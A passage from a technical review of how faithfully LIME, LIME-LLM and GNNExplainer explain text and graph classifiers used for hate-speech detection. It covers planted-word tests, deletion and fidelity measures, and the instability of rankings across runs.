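Cécillon and colleagues discuss only a few examples of disagreement, but they also tested whether text and graph models complement each other. Adding the best learned graph model to the best text model raised the score to 86.3, and adding a set of hand-designed graph measures instead raised it to 87.1. Combining two strong text models gave at most 81.3, hardly more than one alone. If the text and graph models had mostly failed on the same messages, adding the graph should have helped as little as adding a second text model, so these results are good evidence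 that their errors differ. This evidence doesn't depend on explanations of individual predictions.

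## Do the top words show what the text classifier used?

The best evidence for LIME comes from classifiers simple enough to check. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced the method, trained logistic regression and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs so that each classifier used at most ten words in any review. They could read those words directly from the trained classifier, which gave them a correct list to compare with LIME's. They used LIME to pick ten words per review and measured recall, the share of the classifier's own words that LIME picked. Recall averaged over 90% for both classifiers on both sets of reviews.

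Recall doesn't penalise extra words, so if a classifier used three words in a review, LIME could list those three along with seven irrelevant ones and still score 100%. The test also used 15,000 damaged copies per review, three times the software's default. Even so, the test shows that LIME can find the words a classifier used when there are only a few of them.

For a classifier that takes doc2vec vectors as input, no such list exists, because every word can affect every coordinate. The same is true of transformers, the neural networks behind BERT and today's large language models, because each word can change how the network represents the others. Ribeiro and colleagues ran one indirect test on a classifier of this kind, a random forest whose input was the average of a review's word vectors. They marked a random quarter of all words as untrustworthy and checked whether removing them changed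 the prediction. LIME's linear formula predicted these changes more accurately than three rival methods did, for this classifier and three others.

That supports using LIME to predict what happens when many words are removed together, which is close to what its formula is fitted to do. It is weaker evidence about the ranking of individual words, since errors in several weights can cancel out. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a classifier is highly non-linear even near the text being explained.

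### Planting words that decide the label

One way to know which words a neural network uses, and so be able to check an explanation of it, is to plant those words in the training data. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted made-up words into some of the training texts and set the labels of those texts according to the inserted words. A network trained on the modified data correctly classified at least 99.7% of new texts containing the planted words, while a network trained on the original data did no better than chance on them, so the first network must have been using the planted words.

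They tried three rules. In the first, a single planted word decided the label. In the second, that word counted only if another planted word was also in the text. In the third, the order of two planted words decided the label, and neither word had any effect without the other. The table shows how LIME did on BERT with 3,000 damaged copies per text. Each score is the average share of the planted words that LIME ranked first for the one-word rule, or in the first two places for the others.

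| Rule | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| one word decides | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| a word counts only if another is present | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| the order of two words decides | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

LIME almost never missed the decisive word when there was only one, but when the classifier relied on a pair of words, LIME often missed one of them. Its score of 0.59 on pairs is poor, since a method that always found one word of the pair and never the other would score 0.50. Pairs are common in practice. Bastings and colleagues cite sentiment classifiers that learned to react to phrases like "3 out of 10" and largely ignore the rest of the review. A hate classifier might react to an insult only when the text also names a minority. LIME could then list the insult but not the minority's name, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the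 classifier reacts to the insult alone.

Other methods were not reliably better, and a method that works well on one classifier can fail on another. A gradient method, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's vector, scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on BERT in all nine tests. On an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word, it scored only about 0.5 in six of the nine, and LIME scored higher on every two-word rule.

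Planted words are also easier to find than most real evidence, because they fully determine the label. A classifier given hundreds of a user's posts may combine many weak signals, and this test doesn't show how LIME performs in that case. The long reviews had about 200 words, far fewer than the documents in Das and colleagues' study.

### Deleting the top words

A deletion test needs no planted evidence. It removes the top words and measures how far the predicted label's probability falls. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, call this fall comprehensiveness:

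comprehensiveness = p(label | full text) − p(label | text without the top words)

In the radio-host example from the first section, deleting the four slurs lowered the probability from 0.92 to 0.90, so the list of slurs scores 0.02, compared with 0.62 for the host's name.

ERASER contains seven collections of texts in which people marked the passages that support the correct answer. DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaged the resulting drops in probability. They also measured how well each ranking matched the human marks, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The table compares LIME with random rankings. Lengths are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

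| Collection | Average length | Fall, LIME | Fall, random | Human match, LIME | Human match, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 16 | 0.437 | 0.081 | 0.513 | 0.357 |
| CoS-E (common-sense questions) | 28 | 0.223 | 0.072 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 303 | 0.213 | 0.029 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 327 | 0.212 | 0.034 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
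| Movie Reviews | 774 | 0.187 | 0.058 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 3,583 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 4,761 | 0.006 | −0.001 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

Deleting LIME's words lowered the probability more than deleting random words did in every collection, and more than deleting the words chosen by the two other methods, attention and gradients, in six of the seven. In the two collections of very long documents, though, deleting LIME's words hardly changed the probability. Length may not be the only reason. DeYoung and colleagues couldn't run BERT on these documents, and the simpler network they used instead was poor at both tasks, so it may have used little of the real evidence in the text.

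A year later, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) reached a much less favourable result in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They replaced a growing share of the top words with a mask symbol, from none to all of them, and recorded how quickly the classifier's performance declined. Lower scores are better, because they mean performance fell sooner. For a convolutional network, which looks for short runs of words, LIME scored 65.8 on tweets, worse than a random ranking (56.5) and a gradient method (35.7).

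Atanasova and colleagues give only one random score per dataset for three types of network, so the comparison with random is rough. LIME and the gradient method explained the same networks, which makes that comparison sound. LIME scored higher on BERT (42.2 on the same tweets), but gradient methods still beat it there.

The two studies got conflicting results even on the same collection of film reviews. DeYoung and colleagues found that LIME's words mattered about three times as much as random ones, while Atanasova and colleagues gave LIME a score of 59.0 on BERT, worse than the random baseline's 49.3. LIME's score varied a lot between retrained copies of the network, with a standard deviation of 13.7, so part of the disagreement may be noise. The studies also removed words differently (deleting or masking them), measured different outcomes (the probability or the overall performance) and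 used different networks. A good deletion score on one classifier therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

A deletion test also gives LIME some advantage, because LIME ranks words by how much deleting them changes the classifier's output. A high score shows that LIME estimated those effects reasonably well, but not that the same words matter in intact text.

The tests described so far date from 2016 to 2021, and none of them involved doc2vec or a large language model. Their results are a good reason to run new tests on those models, but they can't replace those tests.

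### Comparing the top words with words people marked

Another common test measures plausibility by comparing LIME's words with the ones people consider important. The ERASER results show that plausibility can diverge widely from faithfulness. On the common-sense questions, LIME had the best deletion score of the four rankings tested, but it matched the human marks least well, even worse than random.

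For hate speech, such marks usually come from *HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of about 20,000 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three people labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. For hateful or offensive posts, annotators also highlighted the words that justified the label, about five of the 23 in an average post. In one antisemitic post that the paper gives as an example, LIME's top words for BERT included several that people had also highlighted, yet BERT labelled the post "offensive" instead of "hateful". Several other networks labelled it correctly, and LIME gave different words for each of them.

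The marks are also only as reliable as the labels they justify. Agreement between HateXplain's annotators was 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two researchers reviewed 597 test posts on which a new classifier disagreed with the dataset's labels. They judged 335 of these labels problematic, which is 17% of the 1,922 labels in the test sample. They didn't review posts where the classifier agreed with the labels, so the check can't show how many of those labels are wrong. Still, some words were probably highlighted to justify labels that other careful readers would reject.

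### Running LIME again

An explanation that changes from run to run can't be a reliable account of a fixed classifier. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) distinguish three sources of uncertainty in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*: the random choice of damaged copies, the settings (the number of copies and how much they differ from the original), and differences between cases, since LIME may give sensible reasons for one prediction and odd ones for another.

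Zhang and colleagues' main experiment used synthetic numerical data with eight features. A decision tree divided the cases into six groups, and in each group a different set of three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one case from each group. LIME tended to pick the features that divided the cases into groups, and in three of the groups it picked them in place of the features that determined the label. For one case, they made LIME's altered copies ten times closer to the original, and LIME then found the three features that determined the label.

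This shows how strongly the settings affect LIME's answer, but it shows less clearly that the original answer was wrong. The answer key describes how the researchers generated the labels, not how the random forest predicts them. A forest can learn a somewhat different rule, and the features that separate the groups do affect its predictions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into electronics and cryptography with 92% accuracy. They ran LIME 100 times on each of two posts, asking for three words each time. For one post it chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" every time. For the other it mostly chose uninformative words. Zhang and colleagues say the first explanation makes the classifier look very credible, but Sternlight is a surname and Netcom was an internet provider, so these words may well identify a frequent poster instead of a topic.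 Ribeiro and colleagues had warned about this kind of evidence in the same newsgroup data, because a classifier that recognises posters won't work on texts by anyone else. The explanation for the first post was the same in every run and may also have been faithful to the classifier, but it was no reason to trust it.

Since then, researchers have proposed many ways to make LIME more stable. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) lists versions that choose the copies by a fixed rule, use statistical tests, add prior knowledge through Bayesian methods, or change how LIME samples and weights the copies. It points out that these versions generally still remove words, so a more stable answer is still based on the same damaged texts. Stability also would not have helped with the "not good" review discussed earlier, where the weight of "good" settles on the wrong sign.

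### Replacing words instead of deleting them

LIME's damaged copies are unlike real texts, so when the classifier's output changes, the missing words may have mattered, or the classifier may just be reacting unpredictably to broken text. Bastings and colleagues found signs that this matters in practice. On average, LIME identified the planted words less often when it erased words, which is the software's default, than when it replaced them with a placeholder.

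LIME-LLM avoids broken text by having a large language model rewrite it. For each text it works as follows:

1. It chooses which words to keep and which to replace, giving priority to replacing words that seem important, such as strongly emotional ones.
2. The language model keeps the chosen words exactly as they are and fills the gaps so that the result reads naturally. In half of the 20 rewrites it tries to preserve the classifier's label, and in the other half it tries to change it.
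3. The classifier labels every rewrite.
4. A linear formula like LIME's estimates how much each original word contributed. Rewrites count for more if they are close to the original in both wording and meaning.

Mihaila and colleagues tested this on BERT classifiers with 50 texts from each of three datasets. They scored each method by how well it ranked the words people had marked. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a random ranking and 1 to a perfect one.

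| Method | Film-review sentiment | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Integrated Gradients (needs access to the network) | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first on all three. These scores measure agreement with people, which is plausibility, although Mihaila and colleagues call them explanation fidelity. In the radio-host example, a method that listed the slurs would score higher than one that listed the host's name. This kind of test can't show whether LIME-LLM is more faithful than LIME.

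The design also steers the comparison towards words that people would pick, because the language model draws on what it has learned about hateful posts when it tries to change the label, and the method prefers to replace words that look important. The weights still depend on the classifier, so a replaced slur gets little weight if removing it never changes the output. But there are only 20 rewrites, and an average HateXplain post has 23 tokens. With fewer rewrites than words, many different sets of weights fit the data equally well, and the result depends partly on the method's built-in preferences.

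LIME's own scores also need explaining. A score of 0.336 means that LIME ranked an unmarked word above a marked one about two times out of three, so reversing its list would have produced a better match. Mihaila and colleagues attribute the low scores to broken text. That could explain a score near 0.5, but one this far below suggests that something systematically lowered the marked words' ranks, such as a mistake over which label a positive weight supports. The paper also gives LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, when the default for text is 25. If they used 0.75, a copy missing one word out of 23 would have had a closeness of about 0.01 and a copy missing two would have had almost none, so LIME would in effect have tested one word at a time. Until these points are settled, the size of LIME-LLM's advantage over LIME is doubtful, but its smaller lead over Integrated Gradients doesn't depend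 on them.

Mihaila and colleagues tested only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, and left out HateXplain's normal posts. This is a more basic limit for error analysis, because their results don't cover missed hateful users or wrongly flagged harmless ones. They also tested only short texts, and they acknowledge that a language model's safety rules may affect its rewrites. A rival method that paraphrases whole texts failed on 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because the language model refused to produce toxic text.

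### When the keywords disappear before training

Alsaid (2026), in *Assessing the Performance of AI Models in Misinformation Detection*, used LIME to examine whether these classifiers understand the text or just spot keywords. The data were tweets about the war in Ukraine, sorted into six categories such as "conflict engagement" and "norms and beliefs". Each category had its own list of defining keywords, with 102 keywords across the six lists.

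Alsaid ran LIME on 2,000 random tweets per classifier, took the 20 words with the largest weights in each correctly classified tweet, and calculated what share of the total absolute weight belonged to keywords. Separately, Alsaid removed all keywords from the data and retrained each classifier from scratch.

| Classifier | Keyword share, by LIME | Accuracy with keywords | Accuracy after retraining without them |
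|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) | 16.9% | 97.17% | 88.69% |
| BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads in both directions) | 15.8% | 96.94% | 16.67% |
| convolutional network | 22.4% | 96.69% | 87.06% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 10.4% | 95.61% | 86.25% |
| Random forest | 16.1% | 91.69% | 83.83% |
| AdaBoost (decision trees) | 10.2% | 79.94% | 68.64% |

Alsaid concludes from the low shares that the classifiers mostly rely on context, and cites 89.6% of the weight as falling on words other than keywords. That figure matches only XGBoost's result. The average for the six classifiers is 84.7%.

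LIME gave keywords a slightly smaller share of the weight for the BiLSTM than for RoBERTa. Yet when the BiLSTM was retrained without keywords, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing among six equally common categories. Either LIME badly understated how much the BiLSTM relied on keywords, or the retraining went wrong.

A classifier may depend strongly on a keyword even when that keyword has a low share of the total absolute weight. Suppose a tweet contains one keyword with a weight of 0.30 and 19 other words with an average absolute weight of 0.084. The keyword's weight is more than three times that average, but its share of the total is only 15.8%. Because the calculation ignores signs, random errors in the weights of the other words add up instead of cancelling out, which lowers the keyword's share further.

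Even so, a failed retraining is the more likely explanation for the collapse. The new BiLSTM had a macro F1 of 0.0476, which is exactly what a classifier scores if it gives every tweet the same label. With six equally common categories, that label has an F1 of 2/7 and the other five have 0, so the average is 0.0476. Removing a network's best evidence would normally make its predictions less accurate without making them all the same. The tweets also still contained plenty of evidence, since even AdaBoost, the weakest of the six classifiers, reached 68.64%. Alsaid attributes the collapse to dependence on keywords and a lack of pretrained knowledge, but the BiLSTM started from pretrained word vectors. Alsaid reports only one random seed, and repeating the training with several and checking whether the network could fit its training data would probably settle the matter.

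RoBERTa's results offer some support for LIME. The table shows RoBERTa's keyword share in each category and its F1 before and after the keywords were removed.

| Category | Keyword share, by LIME | F1 with keywords | F1 without | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation and politics | 0.0% | 0.968 | 0.908 | 0.060 |
| Relationship management | 1.6% | 0.976 | 0.903 | 0.072 |
| Conflict engagement | 1.7% | 0.977 | 0.913 | 0.064 |
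| Image curation | 16.4% | 0.968 | 0.864 | 0.104 |
| Cultural agency | 21.6% | 0.968 | 0.873 | 0.095 |
| Norms and beliefs | 60.4% | 0.973 | 0.844 | 0.129 |

The three categories with the highest shares also lost the most. With six categories this is only suggestive, but LIME's weights are probably related to the keywords' importance. The absolute size of the losses is harder to interpret, because Alsaid trained the new RoBERTa for three passes through the data instead of five. The filter also removed only exact matches, so deleting "attack" would leave "attacks" for the new classifier to learn from.

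Deleting words from the test texts shows whether the existing classifier depends on them. Retraining without those words, even flawlessly, doesn't test LIME's explanation, because it only shows whether a new classifier can manage with the remaining words. Suppose every hateful user writes both a slur and the radio host's name, harmless users write neither, and the classifier relies only on the name. Deleting the name would make this classifier miss every hateful user, but a classifier retrained without it would learn to use the slur and lose no accuracy. The original RoBERTa could therefore have relied heavily on keywords even though the retrained one scored 88.69%.

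Retraining does make broken text less of a problem, because the new classifier has learned from texts with the same gaps. DeYoung and colleagues mention a method that retrains after each round of deletions, but they reuse the existing classifier. Reusing it is the right choice for explaining a particular classifier's errors, because a retrained classifier did not make those errors.

The direct test of LIME's 15.8% would be to measure the original BiLSTM's accuracy on its test tweets with the keywords removed, and again with the same number of other words removed at random. Alsaid does not report this test. If accuracy fell to near chance only when the keywords were removed, the low share would be seriously misleading. If it stayed close to 97% without them, the BiLSTM did not need the keywords, and the collapse came from the retraining.

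## Do the influential neighbours show what the graph classifier used?

Researchers have tested GNNExplainer much as they have tested LIME, by planting evidence in the data and by removing what an explanation highlights. Both tests are harder to interpret on graphs. A classifier may not use the planted pattern, and there are two ways to "remove" a connection, which give the same explanation different scores.

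### Finding planted shapes

Ying and colleagues took their main evidence from artificial graphs. For one dataset, they generated a random network of 300 nodes, attached 80 "houses" of five nodes each, and added some random connections. A node's label is its position at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside any house. The connections that form the house serve as the correct explanation. Other datasets had rings of six nodes or three-by-three grids attached to a tree.

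A method did well if it scored the connections inside the shape higher than those outside it. GNNExplainer's accuracy was 17.1% above the alternatives on average, and up to 43.0% above them on the grids, the hardest dataset. The only alternatives were a gradient method and the attention weights of a separately trained network. Ying and colleagues also set the size of each explanation to that of the planted shape, a size that an analyst of real users could not know.

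The GNNExplainer paper's example closest to social media is a classifier that separates question-and-answer threads on Reddit from ordinary discussions. For the question threads, GNNExplainer highlighted two or three central users connected to many others. This explanation is plausible because a few experts typically answer many questions, but that does not show it is faithful to what the classifier used.

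### Why the planted shape can be the wrong answer

A classifier can label nodes correctly without using the whole planted shape, in which case a faithful explanation would fail the test. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) examined this problem in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their objections.

One problem is redundant evidence. If part of a shape is enough to identify the label, the classifier may ignore the rest. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) gives an example from the house data, where the square or the triangle inside a house leads to the correct label nearly as reliably as the whole house. A house has six connections and its triangular roof has three, so an explainer that correctly reported a classifier's reliance on the triangle would miss half of the connections counted as correct.

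A classifier can also have a default label. If it labels users "not hateful" unless there is evidence of hate, there may be no neighbours who explain why a user received that label. This is a particular concern for hateful users the classifier missed, because "not hateful" is the prediction that needs explaining.

If the network was poorly trained and never learned the planted shape, an explainer that fails to find the shape may be right, but it will score badly on the test because of the classifier's failure.

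A trivial method can also score well. Personalised PageRank ranks nodes by how often a random walk visits them if it keeps restarting at the node being explained. It uses neither the classifier nor its prediction. Yet Amara, Ying and colleagues (2022) found in *GraphFramEx* that simple baselines like this almost always beat more sophisticated explainers on the early artificial datasets. A method may therefore score highly on those datasets just because it prefers nearby, well-connected nodes.

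Faber and colleagues designed three new benchmarks to avoid these problems. GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer, another method made for graphs, performed poorly on them. Gradient methods had mixed results, and no method did well on all three.

### Later benchmarks

With the same aim, Agarwal, Queen and colleagues (2022) built a generator of artificial graphs in *Evaluating explainability for graph neural networks*. Its main dataset has 13,150 nodes, and each node's label depends on whether one or two houses touch its immediate neighbourhood. Each explainer had to pick the most important quarter of the nodes or connections.

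They measured accuracy by dividing the number of items in both the chosen set and the correct set by the number in at least one of them. If both sets had ten nodes, an accuracy of 0.10 would mean they shared about two, and 0.32 about five. Unfaithfulness measures how much the classifier's output changes when it receives only the chosen part. It runs from 0, for no change, towards 1. The table compares GNNExplainer with random choices and with SubgraphX, which searches for connected pieces of the graph. GIN is a graph network in which each node sums its neighbours' messages.

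| Explanation | Accuracy: GNNExplainer | Accuracy: random | Accuracy: SubgraphX | Unfaithfulness: GNNExplainer | Unfaithfulness: random | Unfaithfulness: SubgraphX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nodes, GIN | 0.102 | 0.148 | 0.324 | 0.534 | 0.579 | 0.254 |
| nodes, GCN | 0.103 | 0.075 | 0.383 | 0.632 | 0.638 | 0.344 |
| connections | 0.152 | 0.135 | 0.271 | 0.302 | 0.419 | 0.548 |

GNNExplainer picked nodes about equally accurately for both networks, but its accuracy was below chance for one and above chance for the other because the random baseline fell from 0.148 to 0.075. Random choices don't depend on the network, so the two baselines should have been almost equal. Until someone explains the gap, we can't tell from these results whether GNNExplainer beats chance at picking nodes, but it was far less accurate than SubgraphX.

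For connections, which the original method scores, GNNExplainer was slightly more accurate than chance and clearly more faithful. In the same row, the two measures conflict for SubgraphX, which found the planted connections most accurately but made less faithful choices than random selection.

Agarwal and colleagues also made tiny changes to the graph that barely changed the classifier's output, and recorded the largest change in each explanation. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (unrelated), GNNExplainer's node explanations changed by 0.43 on average and its edge explanations by 0.995. An analyst who relies on the edge mask could therefore get an almost unrelated ranking even when the classifier's output has barely changed.

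Averaged over eight explainers, explanations were 56% more faithful when connected nodes were similar than when they were not. This is encouraging for networks of hateful users, who tend to connect to one another. But the users a graph classifier misses may be the ones who differ from their neighbours, and the explanations may be least faithful for them.

More recently, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, compared explainers on eight datasets in which the classifier labels whole graphs, such as molecules. They used F1 to measure how well the highlighted connections matched the known answer. GNNExplainer beat a random ranking on seven of the eight datasets, by 6 to 23 points, but ranked eighth overall.

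The two benchmarks give conflicting results on individual datasets. On molecules that cause mutations, GNNExplainer scored below random in Agarwal and colleagues' test (0.031 against 0.044, a gap that could be noise) and well above it in Luo and colleagues' (31.8 against 20.1). On molecules with benzene rings, it scored above random in the first test and below it in the second. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* describes the same pattern across the field, with the best explainer depending on the dataset, the type of network and the scoring method. Amara and colleagues drew up a decision tree for choosing an explainer, but the best method on a new dataset was one the tree never recommended.

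*BAGEL* (2022), another benchmark, raises the more basic problem that trained models come without true explanations. Even researchers who know how they generated the labels may not know whether the model uses the same evidence. For real users, there isn't even a planted answer, so *Probing GNN Explainers* (2021) tested nine explanation methods on real data by measuring how the classifier's output changed.

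### Removing the explanation or keeping only the explanation

Fidelity measures compare the classifier's output before and after a change to the graph. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, define the two most common ones in terms of p, the probability of the label that the classifier originally predicted:

Fid+ = |p(full graph) − p(graph without the explanation)|

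Fid− = |p(full graph) − p(explanation only)|

Fid+ is the deletion test for graphs. A good explanation has a high Fid+, which means it was necessary, and a low Fid−, which means it was sufficient.

The user with four neighbours shows how the measures can conflict. The neighbours send the messages +2, +2, −1 and −1. The network averages them and adds −0.2 from the user's own posts, which gives a 0.57 probability of "hateful". The table compares two possible explanations. The network still divides by four when some messages are missing, as it does with GNNExplainer's mask.

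| Explanation | p without it | p with only it | Fid+ | Fid− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both hateful neighbours | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| one hateful neighbour | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

Fid+ is higher for the explanation with both hateful neighbours, while Fid− is perfect for the one with a single hateful neighbour, whose message happens to equal the total of all four. GNNExplainer would select both hateful neighbours, because that makes "hateful" most probable. Fid− counts the increase in that probability from 0.57 to 0.69 as an error, so GNNExplainer scores worse for meeting its objective.

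Redundant evidence affects Fid+ as well as planted shapes. If either of two groups of neighbours is enough to keep the label, removing one group changes little, so both get a low Fid+ score and look unimportant. With many neighbours, even the best list can score badly. Gab users have about 290 links each. In a network that averages 290 messages, ten neighbours who each send +2 add only 20/290, or 0.07, to the logit, and silencing all ten would change the probability by less than 0.02. GNNExplainer may still have chosen the right ten, because the classifier may rely on the whole neighbourhood, in which case no short list could explain its prediction.

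Adding irrelevant neighbours to an explanation also doesn't lower its Fid+ score. If two of ten listed neighbours account for the whole effect and the other eight have none, the full list scores the same as the two alone. A count such as "seven of the ten influential neighbours were hateful" could then consist mostly of people who had no influence. Azzolin and colleagues prove that the number of irrelevant connections in an explanation doesn't affect Fid+ or a common variant that removes a random share of the explanation.

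Their alternative removes a fixed number of randomly chosen connections from the explanation. The more irrelevant connections the explanation contains, the less likely this is to remove one that matters. They tested it on a network that produces its own explanations, enlarging the explanation from the top 30% of connections to the top 90%. The common variant rose only slightly, from 18 to 21, while the new score fell from 54 to 34.

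They also prove that a perfectly faithful explanation can be useless. Some networks are injective, meaning that different neighbourhoods always produce different results. For such a network, the only explanation that is both fully sufficient and fully necessary is the user's entire computation graph, whatever the network has learned. A network that takes plain averages is not injective, since two neighbours who each send +2 give the same average as four who do. But in practice almost every neighbour has some effect on an average, so shortening the list to ten always loses some faithfulness.

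Some evidence supports fidelity measures. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) compared explainers on three datasets with known answers, including the houses and rings. Fidelity scores, which are based on removing or keeping the explanation, correlated strongly with scores based on the known answer. An analyst without a known answer might therefore use fidelity to choose between explainers. This support is limited, however, because the houses are among the datasets where the known answer is doubtful.

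### Two ways to remove a connection

Removing a connection can mean deleting it from the graph, so that the network recomputes its averages without it. It can also mean setting its message to zero, so that the network still counts the connection. Di Mauro and colleagues show that the choice can change an explanation's score.

If one removes the two harmless neighbours in the four-neighbour example by silencing them, the average is (2 + 2)/4 = 1 and the probability of "hateful" is 0.69. If one deletes them, the average is (2 + 2)/2 = 2 and the probability is 0.86. The fidelity scores change too:

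| Explanation | Fid+, silencing | Fid+, deletion | Fid−, silencing | Fid−, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both hateful neighbours | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| one hateful neighbour | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.28 |

The single hateful neighbour no longer has a perfect Fid− under deletion, because averaging one +2 message gives the same result as averaging two.

The choice between silencing and deleting a neighbour can even reverse the direction of its influence. Suppose a user's neighbours send +2, +2, +2 and +1. Silencing the last neighbour lowers the average from 1.75 to 1.5, but deleting it raises the average to 2. This mildly hateful neighbour therefore supports the label "hateful" when its influence is measured by silencing, but weakens it when measured by deletion. Both results are correct. Deletion shows what the classifier would predict if the user had never followed this account,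 while silencing shows how much the account's message contributed to the actual prediction.

For a user with 290 neighbours, the choice between silencing and deleting matters little when one removes ten of them, because deletion only changes the network's divisor from 290 to 280. The choice matters much more when one keeps only ten. If those ten send +2 each and the user's own contribution is −0.2, silencing the other 280 gives a probability of 0.47, because the network still divides the ten messages by 290. Deleting the other 280 reduces the divisor to ten and gives 0.86. Depending on the method, an analyst could conclude that the same ten neighbours are insufficient for the label or more than sufficient.

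Di Mauro and colleagues prove that the two meanings always agree if a network sums its messages and the weight of each message doesn't depend on which other connections exist. GIN meets both conditions, and in nine control tests its logits differed by less than 0.00001. Averaging doesn't meet the first condition, and GCN doesn't meet the second because its weights depend on how many connections each node has.

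Silencing a neighbour also differs from deleting it in attention networks, because their weights must add up to 1. In the AGNN example from the first section, the user's own vector has a weight of 0.50, a similar neighbour 0.41 and a dissimilar one 0.08. Silencing the similar neighbour leaves the other two weights unchanged in that layer, but deleting it raises the weight of the user's own vector to 0.86 and the dissimilar neighbour's to 0.14. The change in the prediction after deletion therefore combines the loss of the neighbour with the greater weight on the user's own posts.

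To see how much this matters for GNNExplainer, Di Mauro and colleagues took rankings from PyTorch Geometric's version, which silences messages, and tested each ranking under both meanings. They removed the top 10% to 50% of connections and recorded the change in output. They used 11 pairs of dataset and network type (eight with GCN and three with GATv2, an attention network), with 40 trained models per pair.

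The same ranking scored differently under silencing and deletion in seven of the 11 pairs when measured by the logit, and in nine when measured by the probability. Neither method consistently gave higher scores. On one artificial dataset, silencing gave the higher score for the logit and deletion for the probability. The largest gap in the logit was on Reddit threads, the only social data in the set, where deletion gave the higher score.

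These classifiers labelled whole graphs, such as a molecule or a thread, rather than individual users, and AGNN was not among them. The gaps may therefore differ in size for hate detection, but the ambiguity still applies because it comes from how a layer combines messages.

Using the same meaning in the test as in the explainer is sensible, but it doesn't ensure a good score for GNNExplainer. Di Mauro and colleagues tested whether matching helps by building a second version of GNNExplainer that weakens connections before the network computes its weights. Each version beat the other under its own meaning in only four of the 11 pairs. With Integrated Gradients, another explanation method, this happened in nine.

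### Running GNNExplainer again

GNNExplainer starts from a random mask, so it can rank a graph's connections differently each time it runs. Di Mauro and colleagues ran it five times on each graph with the usual 100 updates and found that the rankings were often only weakly correlated. The classifier and the graph were the same each time, so when two rankings disagree about which connection matters more, at most one can be right.

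One likely cause is that 100 updates barely separate connections that push the prediction in the same direction, so small differences in the random start can still decide their final order. Di Mauro and colleagues tried longer searches of up to 1,600 updates in a separate pilot, but found no number of updates at which they could confirm that the rankings had settled.

An analyst can run GNNExplainer several times and keep only the neighbours who appear in most lists. This removes some neighbours who were listed only because of the random starting point, but it does not correct errors that every run shares, such as the tendency to favour neighbours who support the predicted label.

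Unstable rankings can still be useful. Di Mauro and colleagues also compared GNNExplainer with SubgraphX by deleting equal numbers of connections. In seven of nine comparisons, deleting the connections GNNExplainer chose changed the predicted label more often. GNNExplainer may be better at finding a set of important connections than at ranking them.

### Which way a connection runs

Follows and retweets have a direction. A user chooses whom to follow but usually not who follows them, so following a hateful account is stronger evidence about the user than having a hateful follower. If a program treats every link as mutual, neither the classifier nor the explanation can distinguish these two cases.

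The direction of a link also affects what a score means. Suppose user U posts slurs and has the number 1, while their only neighbour, B, posts nothing hateful and has 0. The link runs both ways, and each of two layers replaces a user's number with the average of their own and their neighbour's. The table shows U's final number after removing one or both directions of the link.

| Removed | By silencing | By deletion |
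|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| U's messages to B | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B's messages to U | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| both | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Removing the link between U and B in either direction halves U's score, because the first layer carries U's own slurs to B and the second carries them back. This makes B seem to be evidence of hate, but B's own posts contribute nothing, so an analyst who read them to learn why B was influential would find no explanation.

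Adding the effects of the two directions would also be wrong. Silencing either direction lowers U's number by 0.25, but so does silencing both, because both are part of the same round trip. Deleting B's messages to U, rather than silencing them, raises U's number, because it is then no longer averaged with any other node's.

Di Mauro and colleagues grouped the two directions of each link into one unit to measure how much the treatment of direction matters for Integrated Gradients. With this grouping, the advantage of matching the test to the explainer appeared in all 11 pairs instead of nine. Grouping suits molecules, because a chemical bond has no direction. In follower and retweet graphs, it would discard the distinction between accounts that a user follows or retweets and accounts that follow or retweet the user.

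### Explanations that score well without explaining

Some graph networks choose an explanation themselves and then predict the label from it. *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple example to show why this design does not guarantee faithful explanations.

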